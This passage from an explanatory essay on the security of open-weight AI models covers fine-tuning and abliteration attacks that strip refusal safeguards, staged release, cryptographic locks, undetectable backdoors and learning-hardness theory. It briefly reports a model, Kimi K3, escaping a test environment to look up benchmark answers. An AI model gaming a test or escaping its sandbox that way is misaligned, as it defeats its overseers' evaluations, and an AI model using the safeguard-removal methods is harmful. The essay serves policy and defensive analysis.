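The organisation with $1 million could attack on the first day, while the fraud ring with $5,000 has to wait until the point shown in the last row of the table. If the developer had hosted the model instead of publishing its weights, it could have retrained the model or closed its fine-tuning service when the paper came out, and nobody would have had weights to alter and upload.

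TAR was in roughly its fourteenth month when a retest broke it by raising the learning rate. More generally, according to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but the best defences hold for only several hundred steps when other teams attack them.

Later methods can also make a frozen model more capable. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or having a model reason in several passes, can make it much more capable than its developer advertised. The developer's tests on release day therefore measure what people could get out of the model with the techniques available then, but some people will still have the weights in five years, when newer techniques may get more out of it.

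Attackers who hold the weights can also try as often as they like. A four-digit PIN protects a bank card only because the machine stops accepting guesses after a few wrong ones. In the earlier example, 12 of 1,200 possible attack settings defeat a safeguard. If a company offered fine-tuning on its own servers and closed an account after ten suspicious runs, an attacker would have about a 10% chance per account of finding a setting that works. They could open more accounts, but each one would give the company another chance to notice. Someone who holds the weights can keep trying until an attack works, which would take about 92 attempts on average.

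The developer cannot see what people do to their own copies of the weights, so it is hard to tell whether a safeguard still works. A year without a reported break may mean that nobody has managed one, or that the people who did are keeping quiet.

### One altered copy can serve everyone

C_t is the price for one attacker. Anyone else pays it only if the first attacker keeps the result private.

The most common kind of tampering is currently abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse. A free tool called Heretic automates it. A user types two lines of instructions and may wait only a few minutes, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. Transformer's report of 11 November 2026 gives a count of more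 than 6,500 for July, but this includes models tagged "uncensored" and "heretic", so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures.

Hugging Face prohibits material meant to damage systems, break into them or generate malware, according to 何 (2026), who summarises Transformer's report in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. In early October it took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that the uploader had openly labelled for offensive hacking. Other models from the same uploader stayed up with labels such as "unrestricted", including a GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face seems to have removed the first model because of its advertised purpose, since the others could presumably do much the same things.

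These counts are good evidence about refusal training, which costs almost nothing to remove, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to a model whose safeguard cost $50,000 to break. A criminal group that had paid that much might well keep the result or sell it, but some people share on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that he objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable. One person with his views and a large budget could break the safeguard and publish the result.

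A shared copy may be worse than the original. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that abliteration often degrades a model, especially a very large one. The two altered models in his organisation's pilot test still complied with 89% and 100% of requests related to terrorism, while 57% of responses across all 27 models were full refusals. These compliance rates don't measure the quality of the help, and a damaged model can agree to help and then give bad advice.

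Size also offers some protection, because few people own the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because somebody with the hardware can run an altered model and let others use it over the internet. At least one company already does this with smaller models. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers modified versions of models like GLM-5.3 through a web browser, and whose co-founder says the aim is to help defenders keep up with attackers. Such a company is at least easier to regulate than the weights themselves. Hadley wants such providers to check who is running altered models at scale, though this wouldn't affect people who can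 run the models themselves.

### Takedowns, ageing and better successors

Takedowns make an altered model harder to find, but they don't remove copies that people already have, and Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if platforms start removing abliterated models. Their effect depends on the safeguard, because somebody who can't find an altered copy has to alter the original, at cost C_t. For a model that relies on refusal training, that might take a few minutes with Heretic, so the takedown barely slows them down. If the safeguard costs $50,000 to remove, hiding the only altered copy could keep out everyone who can't spend that much. Takedowns and tamper resistance therefore make each other more useful, and removing altered copies would do the most good for the models that are hardest to alter.

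Another common reply is that released models go out of date, and they do so quickly. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, solved 81% about three months later. How much ageing helps depends on the kind of harm. An old hacking model becomes less dangerous as long as software owners keep fixing the flaws it can find, but a recipe for a poison will work as well in ten years as it does today. An old model can also fall out of use because a stronger and equally unprotected one is free, which does not reduce the harm.

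K3.1 Pro is also the best recent example of a later release with a better safeguard. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, about 57 points more than K3. Removing it reduced that gain by about 9.5 points, or roughly a sixth. It also left K3.1 Pro slightly below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model that scored 85.7%, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. All of these figures, including DeepSeek's score, are Moonshot's own, and they don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the lost points.

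A safeguard on a later model can protect only the capabilities that model adds. Anyone who wants K3's level of hacking can still use K3. This limit may matter little if the new model is much more capable, as K3.1 Pro is, because most of the danger is in the capabilities the developer can still protect. It matters a good deal for a capability like the poison recipe, where the old model may already be good enough.

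### Testing before the irreversible step

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but a developer can take some reversible steps first. The essay *Staged release* recounts an early use of this idea, in which OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, smaller versions first, and used the time to look for problems.

Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open models, sets out a newer version of staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). A developer might begin with access through its own servers, where it can monitor use, then offer fine-tuning there, or give vetted defenders access early. At each stage it picks the most open option that the evidence supports. If a stage gives a bad result, the developer delays or withdraws the release, which it can still do at that point.

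Casper and colleagues add a possible halfway stage, in which users run part of the network on their own machines and the developer keeps the remaining layers on a server. The developer can disable the model by switching off those layers. However, the user's machine and the server must exchange data for every word of output, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Nobody knows yet how the difficulty of reconstruction depends on the number of layers held back.

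Kimi K3 shows what the approach can do and how little it guarantees. Moonshot began offering the model on its own servers on 16 July 2026. The British and American government testing bodies evaluated it and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The assessment's main findings, as Hadley reports them, were that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Moonshot went ahead and published the weights on 27 July. In August, when anyone could already have a copy, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, as Constantin reports.

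Eleven days is a short test compared with the years that attackers will have. A longer stage would find more, but probably not the most important things, because a determined attacker who knows that the weights are coming has good reason to wait for them and work unobserved. A developer sees mostly careless misuse on its own servers, so it has to pay people to carry out serious attacks, and they too know only current methods. Before releasing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test them and ran its own fine-tuning study to see how dangerous the models could become. It concluded that the models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

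Staging can also give other people time to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares it to the period between the discovery of a software flaw and its publication, when the vendor is supposed to write a patch. With an open model, the patches go into the systems that attackers would target. If banks and software companies get a strong hacking model a few months before everyone else, they can use it to find and fix their own flaws first. Those fixes still work after somebody removes the model's safeguards, so staging deals with part of the problem that no safeguard in the weights can. Staging does little against poisons, because there is no vendor to issue a fix.

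All of this assumes that a developer will withhold a model that does badly in tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names two obstacles to this, which are that competitors will release anyway and that evaluations don't yet give enough confidence to justify withholding. Tse and colleagues suggest setting the limits that trigger action lower for open models than for hosted ones, because the developer has no central control after release, which makes misuse of the same capability more likely.

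## Could cryptography hide a capability inside published weights?

Encryption lets people publish a file that anyone can copy but only people with the key can read. If a developer could lock part of a model this way, it could release the weights once and still choose who uses the dangerous part. For example, a model might have virology capabilities that vaccine laboratories need but that the developer doesn't want to give to everybody. In a locked model, anyone can run the ordinary part, but the virology works only for people with a secret key or the developer's permission.

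Undoing the safeguards described in earlier sections usually took a few hours of computing at most. Breaking a good cryptographic lock could take more computing than anyone can obtain.

### A check that the holder can delete

The simplest lock uses a digital signature. Only the developer's secret key can produce signatures, but anyone can check them with a matching key that the developer publishes. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that runs the model only if the question has a valid signature, and otherwise returns nothing.

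The program is an ordinary model with a signature check in front of it. Nobody can forge the signature, but a weight holder can delete the check and keep the model.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) proposes something similar to authenticate users. It connects a signature verifier in parallel with an image classifier, and only people with the right key get the classifier's real predictions. The paper's guarantees cover attackers with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs. A weight holder can also see that the classifier and the verifier are separate parts.

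A developer could instead train the model to discuss virology only after it receives a password. This hides the check in the weights, but the method closely resembles refusal training, and fine-tuning can probably undo it.

OML 1.0, the most practical design from Cheng and colleagues, helps an owner detect unauthorised use but doesn't prevent it. The owner trains the model to give secret replies to secret prompts, called fingerprints, which identify a copy. If a company runs a fraction α of its queries without permission, an owner who sends n fingerprint prompts will catch it with probability 1 − (1 − α)^n. At α = 5%, 100 prompts give a 99.4% chance of catching it. A model with about 7 billion weights could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy, and at least half typically survived ordinary fine-tuning. This could help an owner collect licence fees from companies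 that offer the model to the public. It can't catch a poisoner with a private copy, because the owner can't send prompts to that copy.

### Hiding a program from the person who runs it

To protect the check, the developer would have to scramble the whole program so that the holder couldn't separate the check from the model, which is called program obfuscation. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first version 2001) defines its strongest form, the "virtual black box", in which anything someone can efficiently work out from the scrambled code, they could also work out by running the program on inputs of their choice. The holder of a model scrambled this way would learn no more from the weights than a customer learns from asking it questions on a server.

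Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. Their argument starts from two small programs that share two secret random numbers, a and b, each 128 bits long:

- The safe returns b if its input is a, and zero for any other input.
- The tester takes another program as its input, runs that program on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

Someone who can only query these programs learns almost nothing. The safe returns b only if they guess a, which has one chance in 2^128 per try. The tester returns 1 only if they give it a program that returns b when given a, and they know neither number. They therefore can't tell the real safe from an empty one that always returns zero.

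Someone with the code can tell immediately whether the safe is empty by feeding the code to the tester. However scrambled the code is, it still returns b when given a, so the tester outputs 1. For an empty safe it would output 0. The person has learned something from the code that no realistic amount of querying could reveal, which a virtual black box forbids.

The rest of the proof joins the two programs into one, with a switch that selects between them, so the holder can in effect run the program on its own code. A program with a fixed input size can't take in its own code all at once, so Barak and colleagues use a form of encryption that lets the holder feed the code in bit by bit.

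The result holds even if the scrambling can take unlimited time, the scrambled program is only approximately correct, and the program has only one bit to hide. Under common cryptographic assumptions, it also holds for threshold circuits of constant depth, which are networks with a few layers of units that each switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. Restricting the method to neural networks therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

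But Barak and colleagues built their unobfuscatable programs to prove that such programs exist, and they call the counterexample "somewhat contrived". A language model may not have the property that makes those programs impossible to obfuscate. The theorem means that a developer can't rely on a general method that works for every program and would have to argue that its own model can be obfuscated securely.

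### The weaker guarantee that cryptographers can achieve

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It concerns two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input, such as one that computes (x + 1)² and one that computes x² + 2x + 1. If an obfuscator scrambles one of them, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell which one.

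Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides how the programmer wrote a program. Its definition doesn't promise to protect any particular secret, but iO does hide a secret if another program of the same size does the same job without exposing it. An attacker can't feasibly tell the scrambled versions of the two programs apart, so anything they could extract from the first they could also extract from the second, which doesn't expose the secret.

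For years, every proposed way of building iO relied on new assumptions, and many of those turned out to be false. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, formally published in 2021, gave the first construction whose security follows from problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. The original version needed four assumptions. By the time of their survey *Indistinguishability obfuscation* (2022), Jain, Lin and Sahai had reduced these to three:

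- Solving a large system of linear equations is hard when random errors have corrupted a small share of the answers.
- There are functions that stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
- In certain groups built from elliptic curves, a particular product of powers looks the same as a random element.

If all three hold in a fairly strong form, iO exists for every program of reasonable size.

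The construction is still far from producing a model that somebody can run. It first builds another cryptographic tool and then converts that tool into iO through several complicated steps, and the 2022 survey lists a version efficient enough to implement as an open problem. A quantum computer could also break the construction, because it depends on elliptic curves. Scrambling methods without security proofs run fast, but they have a poor security record. According to the survey, a 2021 contest for such methods received 97 entries, and all of them were broken before it ended.

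In *OBSCURE*, Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that purely software-based obfuscation "is either insecure or infeasible in practice". Their strongest form of obfuscation adds a small tamper-proof chip to the user's device, so its security depends on whether attackers can open the chip.

### A lock with a proof

If iO were practical, a developer could use it to build a lock with a real guarantee. The developer would need a safe model, which never learned the virology, and a full model, which did. The developer would choose a secret 128-bit key k and a generator G that stretches 128 random bits into 256 random-looking ones, and compute z = G(k). The developer would then write a program that takes a question and a key, and runs the full model if G(key) equals z and the safe model otherwise. Finally, the developer would scramble this program with iO and publish the result.

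The proof that an attacker without the key learns nothing about the virology has three steps:

1. Replace z with a truly random 256-bit string. The attacker can't notice, because the outputs of G look random to anyone who doesn't know the input.
2. G has at most 2^128 possible outputs out of 2^256 strings, so the chance that any key at all produces the new z is at most 2^−128. The full model will then never run, and the program behaves exactly like the safe model alone.
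3. By the definition of iO, a scrambled copy of this program looks the same as a scrambled copy of the safe model padded to equal size.

An attacker can therefore do no more with the locked release than with one that never contained the virology. Searching the code could expose a check wrapped around the model, but with the lock there is nothing for the attacker to find that way.

The guarantee depends on how safe the safe model is. If that model is the full one with refusal training on top, the proof shows only that the release is at least as safe as a scrambled model that refuses, and attackers may get past refusals with clever prompts. The developer would instead have to train the safe model on filtered data, accept the limits of filtering, and still have a full model to put behind the lock.

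### Hidden backdoors

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) use similar tools to study sabotage. They imagine a bank that hires a consultancy to build a model for approving loans. The consultancy plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret signal, and sells applicants guaranteed approval if they make small changes to their forms.

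In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed that such backdoors can be undetectable. Using digital signatures, they could add one to any model, and someone who could only query the model couldn't find a single input on which the altered version behaved differently. Against someone who can read the weights, they managed this only for a few simple kinds of model. In one of these, training starts with a set of random numbers, which the saboteur draws from a slightly different distribution that looks the same.

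Kalavasis and colleagues extended this to neural networks in general. Their method requires the developer, before release, to convert the network into a circuit of logic gates, scramble the circuit with iO, and convert it back into a network that can be published as weights. If iO and one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient test of those weights can find the backdoor, and seeing other people use it doesn't help anyone trigger it on a new input. For language models, the method also needs a way to hide a signal in natural-looking text.

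These results prove that a network can contain behaviour that nobody can find by reading its weights. The construction is purely theoretical, though, and the hidden behaviour is small. A backdoor in a loan model only has to change one decision, while locking a model requires hiding a whole body of knowledge and the ability to use it.

### A separate permission for every answer

A lock with one key fails for everybody once a single laboratory leaks it, and a 128-bit key fits in a text message.

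Cheng and colleagues instead require a separate token for each question. The user computes a short code h(x) from the question x and sends it to the owner, who signs it and sends back a token. The published model answers x properly only if it also receives the right token, so a leaked token works for only one question.

If h(x) hides the question, the owner can charge for an answer but can't tell whether the question concerns vaccines or weapons. If h(x) reveals the question to the owner, the user loses much of the privacy that made running the model locally attractive. A developer worried about misuse would probably have to screen users rather than their questions.

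Two games define security for this scheme. In both, the attacker has the published model and can obtain tokens for N questions.

- **Extraction:** The attacker builds a separate model that needs no tokens. They win if its answer to a new, randomly chosen question is close enough to the original model's.
- **Forgery:** The attacker sees a new question and has to produce a token for it. They win if the published model then gives a good enough answer.

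The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing wins either game with more than a small probability.

An attacker with unlimited computing power and tokens can always copy the hidden capability. If the number of possible questions is finite, they can ask every one and store the answers in a table. Otherwise, they can fit a new model to more and more answers until the error is as small as they like. This is distillation, and it is why Cheng and colleagues settle for security against attackers with limited resources.

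They then claim that iO is enough to achieve it. The developer writes a program that runs the model if the token is valid and returns noise otherwise, then scrambles the program and publishes it. The forgery half of the proof works because an attacker who gets a good answer to a new question must have forged a signature.

The extraction half has a gap. Cheng and colleagues compare the program with an equivalent one in which the check and the model are thoroughly tangled together. They argue that any method for stripping the check from the first would also strip it from the second, which they treat as a contradiction. But it is a contradiction only if the tangled program resists stripping, which is what they need to prove. The lock with one key avoids this gap because its proof compares the locked program with one that doesn't contain the capability.

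### How many answers give the model away

Each authorised answer is also a training example for a copy. Cheng and colleagues use learning theory to bound how many an owner can safely give out. An attacker who fits a new model to N answers gets an average squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

N ≥ A · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here A is a constant and d, the pseudo-dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. A more flexible family takes more examples to learn. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of answers needed. The owner must therefore keep N below this level for each customer and for any group of customers who might pool their answers.

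Keeping the number of answers below the formula's figure doesn't make the owner safe, because that figure is certain to be enough and an attacker may manage with far fewer. The formula also assumes that the attacker can always find the best-fitting model, though learning could be computationally hard. As a rough guide to scale, the 4 billion tokens that were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models would be about 4 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. If the owner allowed each customer 10,000 answers, 400 customers would have to cooperate to collect that many. An attacker who wanted only the virology would need fewer.

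### Computing on encrypted weights

Another design in the same paper uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. The owner publishes encrypted weights, and the user runs the whole model on them to get an encrypted answer. Only the owner can decrypt the answer, and does so only for permitted questions. Under standard assumptions, the user never sees the unencrypted weights or any answer the owner hasn't released.

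Cheng and colleagues estimate that the cryptography multiplies the computing required by 1,000 to 100,000, so an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take between 2.8 hours and 11.6 days. They conclude that this rules it out for large language models at present.

The design also makes the user depend on the owner to decrypt every answer, much as a hosted model does. A user could send back a piece of the encrypted weights and pretend it was an answer. Cheng and colleagues list an optional proof that the user really ran the model, but without it the owner might decrypt its own model for the attacker.

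### What a lock leaves open

All of these methods protect a capability that is already in the weights. None of them stops the holder from adding it.

In the virology example, a weight holder who can't open the lock still has an unlocked model that reads well and knows ordinary biology. They can fine-tune that part on virology papers, as attackers did with filtered models. The cost of an attack on a locked model is

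C = min(C_break, C_key, C_copy, C_teach)

where the terms are the costs of breaking the lock, getting a key from somebody who has one, training a copy on authorised answers, and teaching the unlocked part. Suppose that breaking the lock is impossible in practice, bribing a laboratory worker costs $50,000, buying enough answers costs $30,000, and teaching the unlocked part costs $2,000. C is $2,000, exactly what it would be if the developer had never included the virology.

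A developer could make a model harder to teach by scrambling all of it, including the ordinary part. Fine-tuning a network of scrambled logic gates would probably fail. But like the training locks described earlier, this would also stop honest users from adapting the model. Even with a perfect virtual black box, the attacker could paste a virology manual into the prompt or train an ordinary model on the scrambled model's answers.

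### When to lock and when to delete

Even a perfect lock keeps a capability from an attacker only as well as deleting it would, so deletion is usually the better choice. A model that lacks the knowledge has no key to leak, runs at normal speed, and can't be cracked later. Outsiders can also test it, whereas with a good lock they would have to trust the developer about what is behind it, and the backdoor results suggest that no inspection could show them.

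Locking has an advantage only when some people need the capability and the developer can't serve them another way. In most cases the developer can publish the filtered model and run the full one on its own servers for approved users. That doesn't work for a laboratory that isn't allowed to send its data outside the building. The developer could give the laboratory an ordinary copy of the full model, but one careless employee could then leak all of it. If a locked model requires a new token for every question, leaked tokens expose only the answers to those questions. The case for locking is strongest when the approved users are numerous, must work on their own machines, and can't all be trusted to guard a full copy.

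A lock also lets a developer stage a release without publishing a second model. The developer could give defenders the key to a hacking capability first and publish the key later, though it could never take the key back. There is little point in including something like the poison recipe at all, since hardly anyone has a good reason to want it.

### An encrypted model that nobody can re-encrypt

When a cipher weakens, a messaging service can switch to a better one, but old messages that somebody has recorded stay exposed. A published locked model has the same problem, because attackers can download it today and wait for a better attack.

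Someone holding the weights may not have to wait as long as designers expect for the cryptography to be broken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers that had survived two years of expert review. An AI model working with one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. No deployed system used HAWK, but a locked model that relied on it to check tokens would have stayed exposed.

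A more important result, relevant to homomorphic encryption, came in November 2026. Most homomorphic schemes depend on learning with errors, or LWE, the problem of solving many linear equations when each answer is slightly wrong. LWE is closely related to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Structured versions of LWE, such as Ring-LWE, repeat an algebraic pattern, which makes keys smaller and computing faster but might also help an attacker.

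*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), reports that it does help an attacker with a quantum computer. The running time of Anthropic's new attack grows roughly as n^(log n), where n, the degree, is the size of each structured piece. The running time of earlier attacks grows much faster. Ignoring constants, raising n from 256 to 65,536 multiplies the exponent in the new attack's running time by 4, compared with 256 for an attack that is exponential in n.

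The attack's constants are enormous, however. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break the smallest versions of the American encryption and signature standards. Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024, far below those at which the attack would become useful. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, although CIRG mentions separate recent work that slightly speeds up such attacks on structured lattices. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that Ring-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", and noted that the constants in such attacks often improve.

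CIRG's assessment covers the standards but not homomorphic encryption, whose design suggests that it is more exposed. The American standards mostly get extra security by using more structured pieces while keeping the degree of each piece, n, at 256. Aaronson wrote in a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), that the resources the attack needs rise steeply with the number of pieces. Homomorphic schemes commonly use a single piece with a degree in the tens of thousands, so they lack that protection, and the new attack gains most as the degree grows.

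Schemes also differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. Smart's *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* analysed a 2024 claim of a quantum attack on LWE that its author has since withdrawn. *The Paper*, a forum thread for users of a homomorphic encryption library, quotes Smart's view that the attack would apply to a scheme called BGV but would have to improve "quite a bit" to reach another, TFHE. The 2026 attack works differently, so the same ranking may not hold, but the 2024 case is still a reason to assess each scheme separately.

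CIRG advises users of lattice cryptography to design systems that can quickly switch from one scheme to another. A developer who publishes encrypted weights can't do this, so it has to choose a scheme that will stay secure for as long as the capability is dangerous. Unstructured lattices look like the safer choice, since the new attack doesn't affect them and CIRG regards some of Anthropic's other results as evidence in their favour. But they need larger keys and more computing, and the method is already at least a thousand times too slow.

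## Could learning the harmful skill be made computationally hard?

A cryptographic lock still leaves an attacker free to fine-tune the unlocked part of the model on public documents. To prevent this, a developer would need to make learning the harmful skill from those documents as computationally hard as breaking a good cipher. Theorists have proved, assuming standard encryption is secure, that nobody can learn certain simple functions from examples in a realistic amount of time, however many examples they have.

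### The eavesdropper as a student

Leslie Valiant introduced the usual setting for learning theory in 1984. A learner gets randomly drawn inputs, each with the correct answer, and has to produce a program that answers most new inputs from the same source correctly. A family of functions is efficiently learnable if one learner can do this for every function in the family, in time that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. If the time grows like 2^n, adding 1 to n doubles it, and the problem soon takes too long to solve.

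Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994), turned codebreaking into a learning problem. In public-key encryption, Alice publishes a program that anyone can use to send her coded messages, and keeps a secret key that decodes them. Eve, an eavesdropper, can run the program on as many messages of her own as she likes. Each run gives her a training example for decoding, a coded message paired with its original. If an efficient learner existed for some family of functions that includes Alice's decoder, Eve could give it her examples and then decode the messages other people send Alice.

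Alice's decoder is a short program, so a simple function fits all of Eve's examples, but Eve has to find it. Kearns and Valiant worked out this argument for RSA, a widely used encryption method, and for two related problems about large numbers. The functions that are hard to learn this way include networks with a few layers of threshold units, a simplified kind of neural network. The result holds whatever form Eve's program takes, even if it only has to do slightly better than guessing.

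### A secret parity with noise

In the problem of learning a secret parity with noise, a learner tries to work out a secret string of n bits. Each question is another string of n bits, and the correct answer is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. Some of the answers the learner receives are wrong, and it doesn't know which.

Suppose the secret is 1011. The question 0111 overlaps with it in two places, so the right answer is 0. The table has eight questions, and the learner sees a wrong answer to the third.

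| Question | True answer | Answer the learner sees | Answer if the secret were 1001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0010 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0111 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1011 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1110 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the first four questions tests a single bit, so a learner who trusts their answers gets 1001. But that secret matches only five of the eight answers. Trying all 16 possible secrets identifies 1011, which matches seven answers, while no other secret matches more than five.

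Trying every n-bit secret takes 2^n guesses, which is 16 for 4 bits, about a trillion for 40 and about 3 × 10^38 for 128. Without noise, ordinary algebra would solve the problem easily at any length, by adding questions together until only one bit of the secret is left. Noise makes this harder because errors build up as answers are added. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a sum of four is right about 70% of the time, and a sum of 32 is right about 50.04% of the time, barely better than chance.

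Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a faster method that isolates one bit of the secret using short sums of questions. It groups a huge collection of questions by a block of bits they share, adds questions from the same group so that the block cancels, and repeats this for the next block. For a secret of 1,024 bits, each sum contains about 32 questions, and a vote among several million sums can settle a bit. The time and the number of questions both grow as 2^O(n/log n). Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, describe this as still the state of the art after more than 20 years, along with a variant that needs far fewer questions but more time.

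Ignoring constants, the method reduces the work of finding a 1,024-bit secret from 2^1,024 steps to about 2^102. Doubling the length of the secret raises that to about 2^186, so a cryptographer can still make the problem as hard as needed. Learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind most homomorphic encryption, is a version of noisy parity that uses larger numbers instead of bits.

Parity is hard to learn partly because a nearly correct secret scores no better than any other wrong one. Over all 16 possible questions, every wrong secret matches exactly half of the true answers, even one with three of its four bits right. For a method that improves by small steps, as gradient training does, these scores therefore don't show which steps lead toward the correct secret.

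### Small neural networks that nobody can learn

Later results apply to functions that look more like neural networks. Klivans and Sherstov, in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, studied functions built from units that each check whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. The output is 1 only if every unit's sum does. They proved that an efficient learner for these functions, or for networks with two layers of majority-vote units, would also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. The proof uses ordinary lattices, which Anthropic's recent quantum attack doesn't affect, and it requires the number of units to grow with the size of the input. According to Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, nobody knows whether an efficient learning method exists even for two units.

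The hard cases in that proof involve specially chosen inputs, which a real learner might never meet. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) shows that even with ordinary bell-curve random inputs and exactly correct answers, an efficient learner for networks with two hidden layers would give a fast attack on a close relative of LWE. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends the hardness to a single hidden layer when the answers contain a little random noise, again under a lattice assumption.

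Chen and colleagues also proved, without any assumption, a limit on learners that see only averages over the data, accurate to within some tolerance. These learners, which include noisy gradient descent, need either an impractical number of averages or impractically precise ones. But the bucket method of Blum and colleagues quickly learns noisy parities that depend on only a few bits, which no learner restricted to averages can do. So even a proof that gradient training can't teach a model some skill wouldn't rule out an attacker who uses a different kind of algorithm.

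Chen and colleagues also prove that, above a certain fixed depth, some networks are hard to copy even for a learner who can choose every question and always gets the exact answer. So distillation, which trains a copy on a network's answers, isn't feasible for every network. But the networks in the proof contain something like a cipher. A language model learned its skills from text, so a student model can learn them from text too.

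### What a proof for published weights would need

A guarantee for published weights could take the same form as the argument about Eve. The developer would pick a problem P that everyone believes is hard. It would then have to prove that any method for turning the weights θ and the public harmful documents into a capable model could also be used to solve P, with only a little extra work. If solving P takes at least T operations and the extra work takes t, then any successful attack takes at least

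T − t

operations. This would hold for attacks that nobody has thought of, because the proof wouldn't depend on how the attack works. No experiment can do that.

It would also meet the condition Rosati and colleagues set in October, that a guarantee has to limit the attack itself. They set it after showing that deleting information doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

The plan runs into trouble with the extra work. In the original argument, Eve makes the training examples from the code she wants to break, so a learner that succeeds on them has broken the code. To copy this, someone trying to solve P would have to encode it in the harmful training data. But that data consists of virology papers that other people wrote for other reasons, and P isn't in them. The developer controls only the weights, so P would have to go there.

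Suppose a developer published a model that nobody could retrain on virology without solving P. An attacker could still avoid P by training from random weights, using a different architecture, or fine-tuning somebody else's open model. The guaranteed cost therefore can't exceed the rebuild cost R, however hard P is, so at best P removes the head start that the published weights provide.

### Why virology is not like noisy parity

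A hardness theorem about a family of functions means that no efficient learner can handle every member, but most of the members people care about may still be easy. Companies routinely train networks with dozens of layers, even though the theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every two-layer network. The hard members usually contain a randomly chosen secret, such as a key or a hidden parity. Nobody designed the facts of virology to be hard to learn, and textbook writers try to make them easier.

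There is also direct evidence that ordinary training can teach these subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a model without their filter, it learned the biology that the filter was meant to keep out. The developer only needs to protect against skills that a model has learned or soon will, and ordinary training wouldn't teach a skill that was as hard to learn as a long noisy parity.

Partial knowledge also helps in most of these subjects. A model that knows half of a laboratory procedure predicts the next sentence of a manual better than a model that knows none of it, so each training step can improve it a little. I suspect this matters more than anything about particular documents. To prevent this, a developer would have to turn a subject that people learn bit by bit into one where partial knowledge doesn't help at all, without being able to edit the textbooks.

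A developer might try to make biology hard to learn by using a secret function, as hard to learn as noisy parity, to scramble the model's activations that represent biology. An attacker who attached a small new component to those activations would then learn nothing. But they could instead train new layers on the original text, which would take as much training as learning biology does with the help of the model's English and general reasoning. If the model still answered ordinary biology questions well, they could also use its answers as training text.

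### General competence is already a head start

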